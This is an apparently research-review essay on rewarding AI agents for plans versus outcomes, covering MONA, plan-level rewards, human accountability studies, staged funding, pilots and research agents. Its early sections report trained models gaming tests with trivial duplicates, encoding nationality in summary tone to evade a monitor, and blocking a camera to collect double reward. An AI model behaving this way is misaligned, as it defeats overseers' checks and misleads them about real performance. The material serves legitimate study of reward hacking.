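MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might weaken a test and then pass it. With MONA, weakening the test earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to choose an action for its effect on later rewards. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick.

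Researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, and this score had ten times the weight of the judge's score.

Suppose ten varied tests score 0.9 for correctness, and the program passes 60% of them. The total reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.69. Ten copies of one easy test could also score 0.9, and a trivial program could pass them all, for a total of 1.09. Ordinary training rewards the easy tests with the extra 0.40, so they become more common. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.09 in both cases.

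The models behaved as this calculation predicts. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times for a sorting problem, using a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

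In the second setting, the model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. By design, the applicant's nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

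The ordinary model scored above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for Welsh applicants and unfavourably for English ones, and then to read the nationality from the tone. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often agents did each, using data released by Farquhar and colleagues. After ordinary training, agents blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal forecasts,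 the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

### What bad forecasts cost

MONA relies on the overseer for all long-term planning. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's forecasts match what an expert would go on to achieve, an agent trained perfectly on them does at least as well as the expert. If the forecasts are poor, the agent may not learn the task at all.

In the grid, each wasted step lowers the eventual reward by 0.01, so a move in the wrong direction lowers it by about 0.02, counting the step back. In their noisiest published example, Farquhar and colleagues added errors with a standard deviation of 0.9 to the forecasts. An overseer with errors that large would rate the right move above the wrong one only about 51% of the time.

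The researchers fixed this by also counting a few later rewards, which gave the agent some foresight of its own. Even with very noisy forecasts, they could find a planning horizon long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera. However, they knew how many steps blocking the camera took, whereas the developer of a real agent would have to guess.

Heath replaced the ideal forecasts with simple models that had learned to predict intended and unwanted behaviour. The best version never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about learned forecasts. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. The agent could barely push one box, so it had little chance to cheat, which requires two.

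Seeing what happens next can improve forecasts, but it can also bring back the reward hacking. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with the reward a fixed copy of the model earned by using that summary to make a decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to tone too. An expert forecaster could cause the same problem by noticing the hidden signal and correctly predicting a high reward. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step is a good idea, even though this may be a less accurate guide to the final score.

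MONA also rules out some excellent strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that top players first thought was a blunder. An overseer would have expected that move to turn out badly, so training with MONA would probably not have taught it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety research, includes this kind of training among its methods and acknowledges that it reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. Agents now carry out much longer tasks, so that advice may need revisiting.

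MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the coding task, a model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The model could also learn to describe its actions in ways that win the overseer's approval.

This limits how much MONA helps with research plans, because an agent that writes a whole plan at once takes only one step. If its reward depends only on the plan, it already has no incentive to tamper with later results. It can still gain by flattering the evaluator, which MONA doesn't prevent.

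### Scoring the plan, the work and the report separately

Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) provide some evidence in *DecomposeR* that rewarding plans can improve results. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions that need long reports with sources. The model first writes a plan as a diagram of linked tasks. Some tasks are web searches, others combine the findings of several searches, and the last one writes the report. After seeing the search results, the model revises the plan once.

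Training has two stages. In the planning stage, the reward depends only on the revised plan:

- 40% for covering a list of criteria for the question, measured by how close the plan's wording is in meaning to each criterion
- 30% for searches that are relevant and don't repeat each other
- 30% for structure, such as having several distinct branches and using the same evidence in more than one

A plan that breaks the format rules gets zero. The planner then stays fixed while the model learns to carry out its plans, using a second reward. Half of that reward depends on whether each branch covers the points the plan assigned to it. The other half depends on the final report, and combines a judge model's score with a measure of how much of the branches' content the report uses.

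Hussain and colleagues tested whether the plans themselves had improved by giving plans from four planners to the same outside model, GPT-4.1, which carried them out and wrote the reports. The table shows the reports' scores on three benchmarks.

| Planner | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after imitating example plans | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| The same, then trained on a reward for the final report | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
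| The same, then trained on the plan reward | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5, with instructions but no extra training | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

Training on the plan reward raised the scores by 3.7 to 8.1 points, more than training on the final report did. In this study, another model carried out the trained model's plans and the reports improved, whereas nobody carried out the plans in the study by Goel and colleagues.

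The comparison between the two rewards is less conclusive. The model rewarded for its final report learned to plan and write together from a single score, while the model rewarded for its plan received a detailed score for the plan alone. The plan reward may have worked better because it contained more information, because the model learned one skill at a time, or for both reasons.

The "result" was also a report that judge models scored against lists of criteria, and the plan reward measures coverage of similar lists, so better coverage in the plan should lead fairly directly to better coverage in the report. The same method might help far less with untested scientific ideas, because whether they are true depends on much more than coverage. Hussain and colleagues also acknowledge that measuring similarity in meaning can give too much credit to text that is on topic but incomplete.

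Part of the success came from evidence the system gathered while searching. When the planner couldn't revise its plan after searching, the full system's scores fell by 3.9 to 6.7 points.

### Holding people to account

Psychologists have compared the two approaches in people by telling some they will have to justify how they decided and others that only the outcome will count. Early experiments mostly favoured judging the process. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) had students invest in a product, told them it had done badly, and let them decide how much more to spend on it. Students who expected to be judged on their decision process put in less extra money than those who expected to be judged on the outcome.

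The advantage seems to depend on the task. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people learned to predict a quantity from several clues. Holding people accountable for their process improved their judgements when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer. It gave no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. The researchers argue that having to justify a judgement encourages people to use explicit rules, which suit only the simpler tasks.

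The largest experiment, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for following good reasoning practices, and the gap widened over time. Both groups did better than forecasters who were accountable for neither. But the forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge that was more useful to others.

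The amount of feedback probably explains much of the contrast with the investment experiment. Simonson and Staw's students had seen one bad result, while the forecasters answered many questions and could learn from how each one turned out. A forecaster can also learn things from results that nobody knew when the guidelines for good reasoning were written. An AI agent that trains on thousands of quick tasks is like the forecasters, while one that gets to run only three large experiments is closer to the students.

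### When to use which

If errors were purely random, cost would settle most cases in favour of judging plans. Training needs about 1/r² times as many attempts when the reward has a validity of r, so judging plans is cheaper than running them if

cost of scoring a plan ÷ cost of running it < (r of the plan score ÷ r of a single result)²

Suppose the plan score has an r of 0.2 and a single result has an r of 0.8. The right-hand side is then 1/16. For an experiment that takes 65 GPU-hours, the average in Wang and colleagues' work, scoring the plan would be a more efficient use of compute if it took less than about four GPU-hours, which is far more than judge models normally need.

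The case for rewarding plans is stronger when results are noisy. If a single result also has an r of only 0.2, as might be true of a start-up's revenue, waiting for it is no more accurate than judging the plan. But if the task is repeated 25 times, with independent luck each time, the average result would have an r of about 0.71.

The calculation leaves out consistent errors, such as a judge model's bias toward confident wording. Scoring more plans doesn't remove these errors. Results have the same problem if the agent can tamper with the measurement, as in the loan and camera experiments. The choice between rewarding plans and rewarding results then depends on which weakness the developer can detect and fix. A program's tests are easier to protect from the agent than a customer's satisfaction.

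When results take too long to arrive, a developer may have to reward the plan instead. A reward that arrives five years after the proposal is useless for training a model that its developer will replace within months. Shorter delays still make learning harder, because a single result at the end of 200 actions doesn't show which of them mattered. Rewarding results that arrive partway, such as those from a small pilot experiment, partly avoids this problem.

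Reversibility matters because an agent can learn from results only if some attempts go badly. In the group training that Goel and colleagues used, eight equally successful attempts would each receive an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. An agent can be allowed to crash a program in a sealed test environment, but not to learn by giving a wrong drug dose or deleting a customer database. For actions like these, a developer needs a simulator or an evaluator who judges the plan first.

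A plan-level reward also requires a sufficiently accurate evaluator. For specific proposals in a well-studied field, such a reward can probably guide at least the early part of training. For vague proposals, where validity is much lower, even a small consistent bias could outweigh what the evaluator gets right. Slow results don't make the reward more accurate, so a developer with vague proposals and slow results may do better to have the agent propose smaller experiments, whose results arrive soon enough to use.

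## Which evaluation designs make judgements of plans more accurate?

The designs with the best evidence all use results from work already carried out. In machine learning, small pilot runs predict larger ones well, judge models choose better experiments after reading the records of earlier ones, and agents find better ideas when they learn how their previous ideas turned out. Releasing money in stages probably helps too, but the evidence comes from observational studies of investors and funders. Partial lotteries save money but have no proven effect on research quality. The case for running a random sample of rejected plans, and for comparing plans in pairs, rests mainly on argument.

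### A hundred plans and money for ten

Suppose a developer has 100 plans, enough computing time to run ten, and an evaluator whose scores correlate with the plans' true values at r = 0.3. The developer needs only one good plan. The table shows how far above average the chosen plan will be, in standard deviations of true value.

| How the developer chooses | Plans run | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
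| Trust the top score | 1 | 0.75 |
| Run 10 random plans and keep the best | 10 | 1.54 |
| Run the evaluator's top 10 and keep the best | 10 | 2.00 |
| Run everything and keep the best | 100 | 2.51 |

The ten highest scores average about 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so those plans' true values average 0.3 × 1.73 = 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. The ten plans' true values still vary almost as much as those of random plans, with a standard deviation of 0.96. The best of ten plans is on average 1.54 of these smaller standard deviations above the group's mean, so keeping it gains 0.52 + 1.54 × 0.96 = 2.00.

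Most of that gain comes from the runs, but the weak evaluator is still useful. Without it, the developer would have to run about 27 random plans to do as well, so screening saves about 17 runs, or 1,100 GPU-hours at 65 hours each.

These figures are based on the assumptions that values and scores follow bell curves and that running a plan measures its true value exactly. If a single result correlated at only 0.5 with the true value, running ten random plans would gain 0.77 and running ten screened plans would gain 1.24. Screening would add about as much as before, but this would be a larger share of the total gain.

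The example also assumes that the developer can discard nine plans. A funder that pays for ten projects in full gets all ten, and their average is only 0.52 above the mean, whatever the funder learns along the way. To do better, the funder has to stop paying for weak projects before they have used up the money.

### Releasing money in stages

Venture investors usually give a start-up a small sum first and more if it does well. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014) illustrates why with a made-up project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000; otherwise it is worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, so paying the full amount at the start loses $10 on average.

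Now suppose the investor can run a test first. The test has a 10% chance of a good result. A good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%, and a bad result rules success out. After a good result, the project's expected value is 0.10 × $10,000 − $110 = $890. Since the chance of a good result is 10%, the test is worth up to $89.

This test never misses a success. If it missed half of them but gave good results at the same overall rate, the chance of success after a good result would be 5%. The test would then be worth 0.10 × ($500 − $110) = $39, so it would still be worth running if it cost less than that.

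Investors need such tests because their first impressions predict returns poorly. Kerr and colleagues studied a successful venture firm and found that, among the companies it funded, partners' first scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns. The firm had to divide later rounds of money among these same companies.

It is harder to show that staging itself improves results, because investors choose when to use it. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors checked on them more often in research-intensive industries, where outsiders find it hardest to judge progress. *The Causes And Consequences Of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Tian, 2011) found that staging made firms more likely to go public and to survive afterwards, but only when the investor was far away, perhaps because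 nearby investors can learn the same things by visiting.

Staging also favours ideas that are cheap to test. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes investors giving a little money and little supervision to many more start-ups, and abandoning more of them. Innovation shifted towards products whose prospects become clear quickly, and away from complex technologies whose early experiments cost more and reveal less. An AI agent that had to show an early improvement to keep its computing time would probably make the same shift.

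### Red, yellow and green

Public funders rarely pay out grants in stages, but the US energy research agency ARPA-E actively manages its projects. The National Academies' *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations* reports that awards average $2.3 million and that a programme director rates each project every quarter as green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (has missed a major milestone and may not recover). The director can also change a project's targets, budget or length.

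The agency seldom uses its strongest power, which is to end a project early. It did so in 25 of 440 completed projects, or about 6%, while budgets grew by $0.2 million on average. Some patience seems justified, because about a third of red ratings improved by the next quarter. Stopping every project at its first red rating would have ended some that recovered. However, directors added or removed milestones in at least 45% of projects, so a rating could also improve because the target had become easier.

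*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that they shortened or cut were less likely to produce early research outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size. The staff may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted sound ones. Separating these explanations would require randomly choosing some struggling projects to leave alone.

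### Small pilot runs

The strongest evidence for pilots comes from choosing training data for language models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 model sizes and three random seeds. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly identified the better of two datasets for a model with a billion parameters about 80% of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 0.81.

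A 150-million-parameter pilot took roughly 2% of the compute of a full run, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size and so compute grew with the square of the size. If pilots worked this well for the 100 plans, the developer could pilot all of them with the compute of about two full runs and use the rest of its budget to fully run the seven that did best. The expected gain would be about 2.4, close to the 2.51 from running all 100 in full.

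A pilot's accuracy depends on what it measures. A small model gets most hard questions wrong, so counting its correct answers is a poor way to judge its training data. Magnusson and colleagues also recorded how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. With measures like this, pilots using 0.01% of the full compute correctly predicted which dataset was better more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks. On another benchmark, BoolQ, pilots of almost any size were useless. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at one size.

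A billion parameters is still small for a language model, and the study doesn't show whether the rankings hold for models hundreds of times larger. Pilots that are too small can also mislead, as they did when the agents abandoned their most ambitious hypothesis after inconclusive experiments.

Pilots seem less common in the social sciences. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) found that 991 (about 9%) of 10,905 economics trials registered between 2016 and 2025 reported one, though some researchers probably ran pilots without mentioning them. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026), a mathematical analysis, concludes that the best design depends on the pilot's budget. When the budget is very small, testing a treatment on one well-chosen group can lead to better decisions about larger trials than testing it on a representative sample. One likely reason is that an effect is easier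 to detect in a group where it is large.

### Drawing lots near the funding line

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* recommended this after finding no agreement between reviewers of good NIH applications. *Research Funding*, an article in favour of such lotteries, says they would also reduce favouritism and free the money now spent on ranking the top applications.

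A lottery can't choose better projects than an informative score would, but it makes sense if the scores within the pool contain so little information that they aren't worth the cost of producing. For NIH, that depends on how wide the pool is. In the grants that Fang and colleagues analysed, a score one percentile point better was associated with about 9.6 more citations, though part of that trend may be spurious. If NIH had drawn a third of the grants in the top 20 percentiles at random instead of taking the best-scoring third, the winners would have averaged about 64 fewer citations each, over a fifth of the average. With a pool only five percentiles wide, the loss would be about 16 citations.

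Germany's Volkswagen Foundation tried a partial lottery in a programme for risky research, which awarded 183 grants from over 5,000 applications. A jury that didn't know the applicants' names picked some winners, and the foundation drew others at random from the proposals the jury considered fundable. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), published by DORA, an organisation that works to improve research assessment, reports that the two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers. But even if the comparison had included all 183 grants, split equally between the groups, it would have failed to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time.

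The British Academy has awarded its small grants by lottery since 2022, and about 60% of applicants qualify for the draw. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round, with a larger share from Asian and Black researchers. This growth partly defeats one of the trial's aims, reducing the assessors' workload. The research outcomes are not yet known, and the Academy has extended the trial to 2028.

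Another German funder first selects proposals by lottery, then reviews only those. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this costs 68% less than ordinary review. In the 100-plan example, drawing 50 plans at random and having the evaluator score only those would lower the final gain from 2.0 to about 1.9. That loss is worth accepting when reading proposals is expensive, as it is for expert panels, but the lottery saves almost nothing when a judge model can read a plan in seconds.

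### Accepting a study before its results exist

Some scientific journals offer a format called Registered Reports. Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data, reviewers suggest changes, and the journal promises to publish the study regardless of the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The reviewers only have to judge whether the study would be informative whatever the outcome, which is much easier to tell from a written plan than whether the hypothesis is right.

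*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. 44% of the Registered Reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers. Much of this gap probably arises because ordinary journals and authors leave failures unpublished, although researchers may also choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. The study is evidence that Registered Reports make the published record more complete, but it doesn't show that reviewers became better at picking studies.

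A complete record also matters for training judge models. Mule's team built its training pairs from public leaderboards, which mostly list methods that someone thought worth publishing. A judge trained on these pairs may see too few outright failures to learn to recognise them.

### Giving the judge past results

Showing a judge the results of earlier experiments improves its choice of plans, as well as the correlation between its judgements and outcomes. Wang and colleagues repeatedly gave Claude Opus 5 sixteen proposed experiments and let it choose three, then measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the sixteen. In one setting, training a small language model, random choices fell short by 0.0132 on the measure used. Opus 5 fell short by 0.0028 without records of earlier experiments and by 0.0007 with them. Across five settings, records reduced the shortfall by an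 average of 58%.

Records from other settings also reduced the average shortfall, by 52% in a separate comparison, but they made results slightly worse in one of the five settings. When the task was to make a model generate text faster, a simple method that looked up similar past experiments made better choices than Opus 5 did with the same records.

The benefit was smaller over a longer search. In five trials of eight rounds each, Opus 5 could run three experiments per round. Starting with 244 records raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%, or by 11.6% if the records came from other settings. At that setting's average GPU time per experiment, the 244 experiments would have taken about 4,400 GPU-hours, compared with about 430 for the 24 experiments in each search. Records are therefore worthwhile if they already exist or if many later searches will use them, but few developers would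 produce them for a single search.

A developer can instead retrain the judge on results. Training the judge to explain its choices may make it less accurate. In a test by Mule and colleagues, a version of their small model that wrote out its reasons was right 71.4% of the time, while a version that only named the better idea was right 77.1% of the time. Retraining has to continue while the proposer is learning, because a fixed judge can become worse than chance, as happened in the study by Lin and colleagues.

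### Running some of the rejected plans

If a developer runs only the plans its judge scores highly, it will find out which of those scores were too high, but it won't find the good plans that were scored too low. Retraining on those results can't correct the scores that were too low. One solution is to also run a few low-scored plans chosen at random.

In the 100-plan example, running the top eight plans and two drawn at random from the other 92 would lower the expected gain only slightly, from 2.00 to about 1.96. If the analysis counted each random plan as representing 46 of those 92, the developer could estimate how the judge performs across the whole pool and avoid the range restriction that weakens most studies of grants.

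But carrying out two low-scored plans per round provides information slowly. After 50 rounds the developer would have results for 100 such plans, and a correlation calculated from them would still typically be off by about 0.1. An agent that runs short experiments could collect 100 results in days, but a grant agency with one round a year would need 50 years.

No study seems to have measured how much such a sample improves a judge. ARPA-E does something similar without randomising. Its directors can fund projects that outside reviewers scored lower, and the National Academies found no evidence that those projects did worse, but too few projects had finished for a proper statistical comparison. The directors also chose projects they believed in, so the results are weak evidence of how a typical low-scored proposal would do.

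### Numbers or pairs?

If a forecaster predicts that a change will raise accuracy by two points, the developer can compare the prediction with the result, whereas a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't allow such a precise check. The developer can then correct the forecaster's habits. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions were somewhat exaggerated in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

Forecasts can also cover single steps. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent writes down its beliefs before each action, predicts whether the next check will pass, and states whether it trusts that prediction. A program then compares the forecast with what happened. Because a long task can produce many forecasts, this gives far more feedback than one result at the end. However, predicting whether a test will pass is much narrower than predicting whether a research idea is good.

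Judges who compare plans in pairs don't have to decide what a score of 7 means, and any two executed plans with different results provide a training example. But a comparison doesn't show whether the better plan is worth running. Among human reviewers, differences in how they use the scale may also be a minor problem, since correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers removed only about 1.5% of the disagreement in Norwegian grant reviews.

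Comparing every pair among 100 plans takes 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only 99, but one wrong judgement can eliminate the best plan. If the best plan has an 80% chance of winning each comparison, it will win all seven rounds only 21% of the time. A developer could instead compare each plan with a dozen random others and rank the plans by their wins. Nobody seems to have tried this method, separate scores and forecasts on the same executed plans, so it is unknown whether this method works better than the other two.

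### Agents that learn from running their ideas

A modestly accurate evaluator can still speed up an agent that also runs experiments. The models Zheng and colleagues tested picked the better of two programs only about 61.5% of the time. Their agent, ForeAgent, predicts which candidate programs will do well, then runs its choices to verify them. It reached its final performance six times as fast as agents that relied only on running programs, and did 6% better. This fits the 100-plan example, where a weak evaluator saves many runs.

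Other agents use results to generate their next ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, a language model proposed a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, and an automated system wrote the code and ran the experiments. The model was then given the earlier ideas and their results. For part of the next batch it combined successful ideas, and for the rest it tried something different. The table shows the best results after up to ten batches.

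| Task | Starting program | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model to solve maths problems | 48.0% correct | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training a small language model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Feedback clearly helped the search. On the language-model task, the best idea from three batches of search with GPT-5 beat the best of the same number of ideas proposed without feedback. On the maths task, the narrow lead over the best human is weak evidence of an advantage, because 69.4% was the highest of 500 measurements on the same questions and is probably partly luck. The rise from 48% is much too large for luck to explain.

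The same researchers also used the results as a reward for reinforcement learning, which worked less well. On the language-model task, the average reward of a 30-billion-parameter model's ideas rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each batch didn't improve. The number of ideas that were versions of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end.

The reward probably encouraged this, because an idea that failed to run earned zero and complicated ideas failed more often. The model learned to propose simple changes that nearly always ran. Even the final average reward was below the 0.307 that the unmodified program would have earned, so much of the improvement may have come from fewer crashes rather than better ideas.

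Reinforcement learning could also take much more compute than search. With 128 ideas per step, eight GPUs per idea and 25 minutes per run, the training would have used up to 29,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,700 for a ten-batch search. The researchers briefly tried penalising ideas that resembled each other, without clear gains. In these experiments, search was the better way to use results for someone who needs one excellent idea.

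Both methods depend on a test the agent can't exploit. During early development, several ideas gave the model access to the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this. They ran every experiment at a small scale and did not check whether the winning ideas would help larger models.
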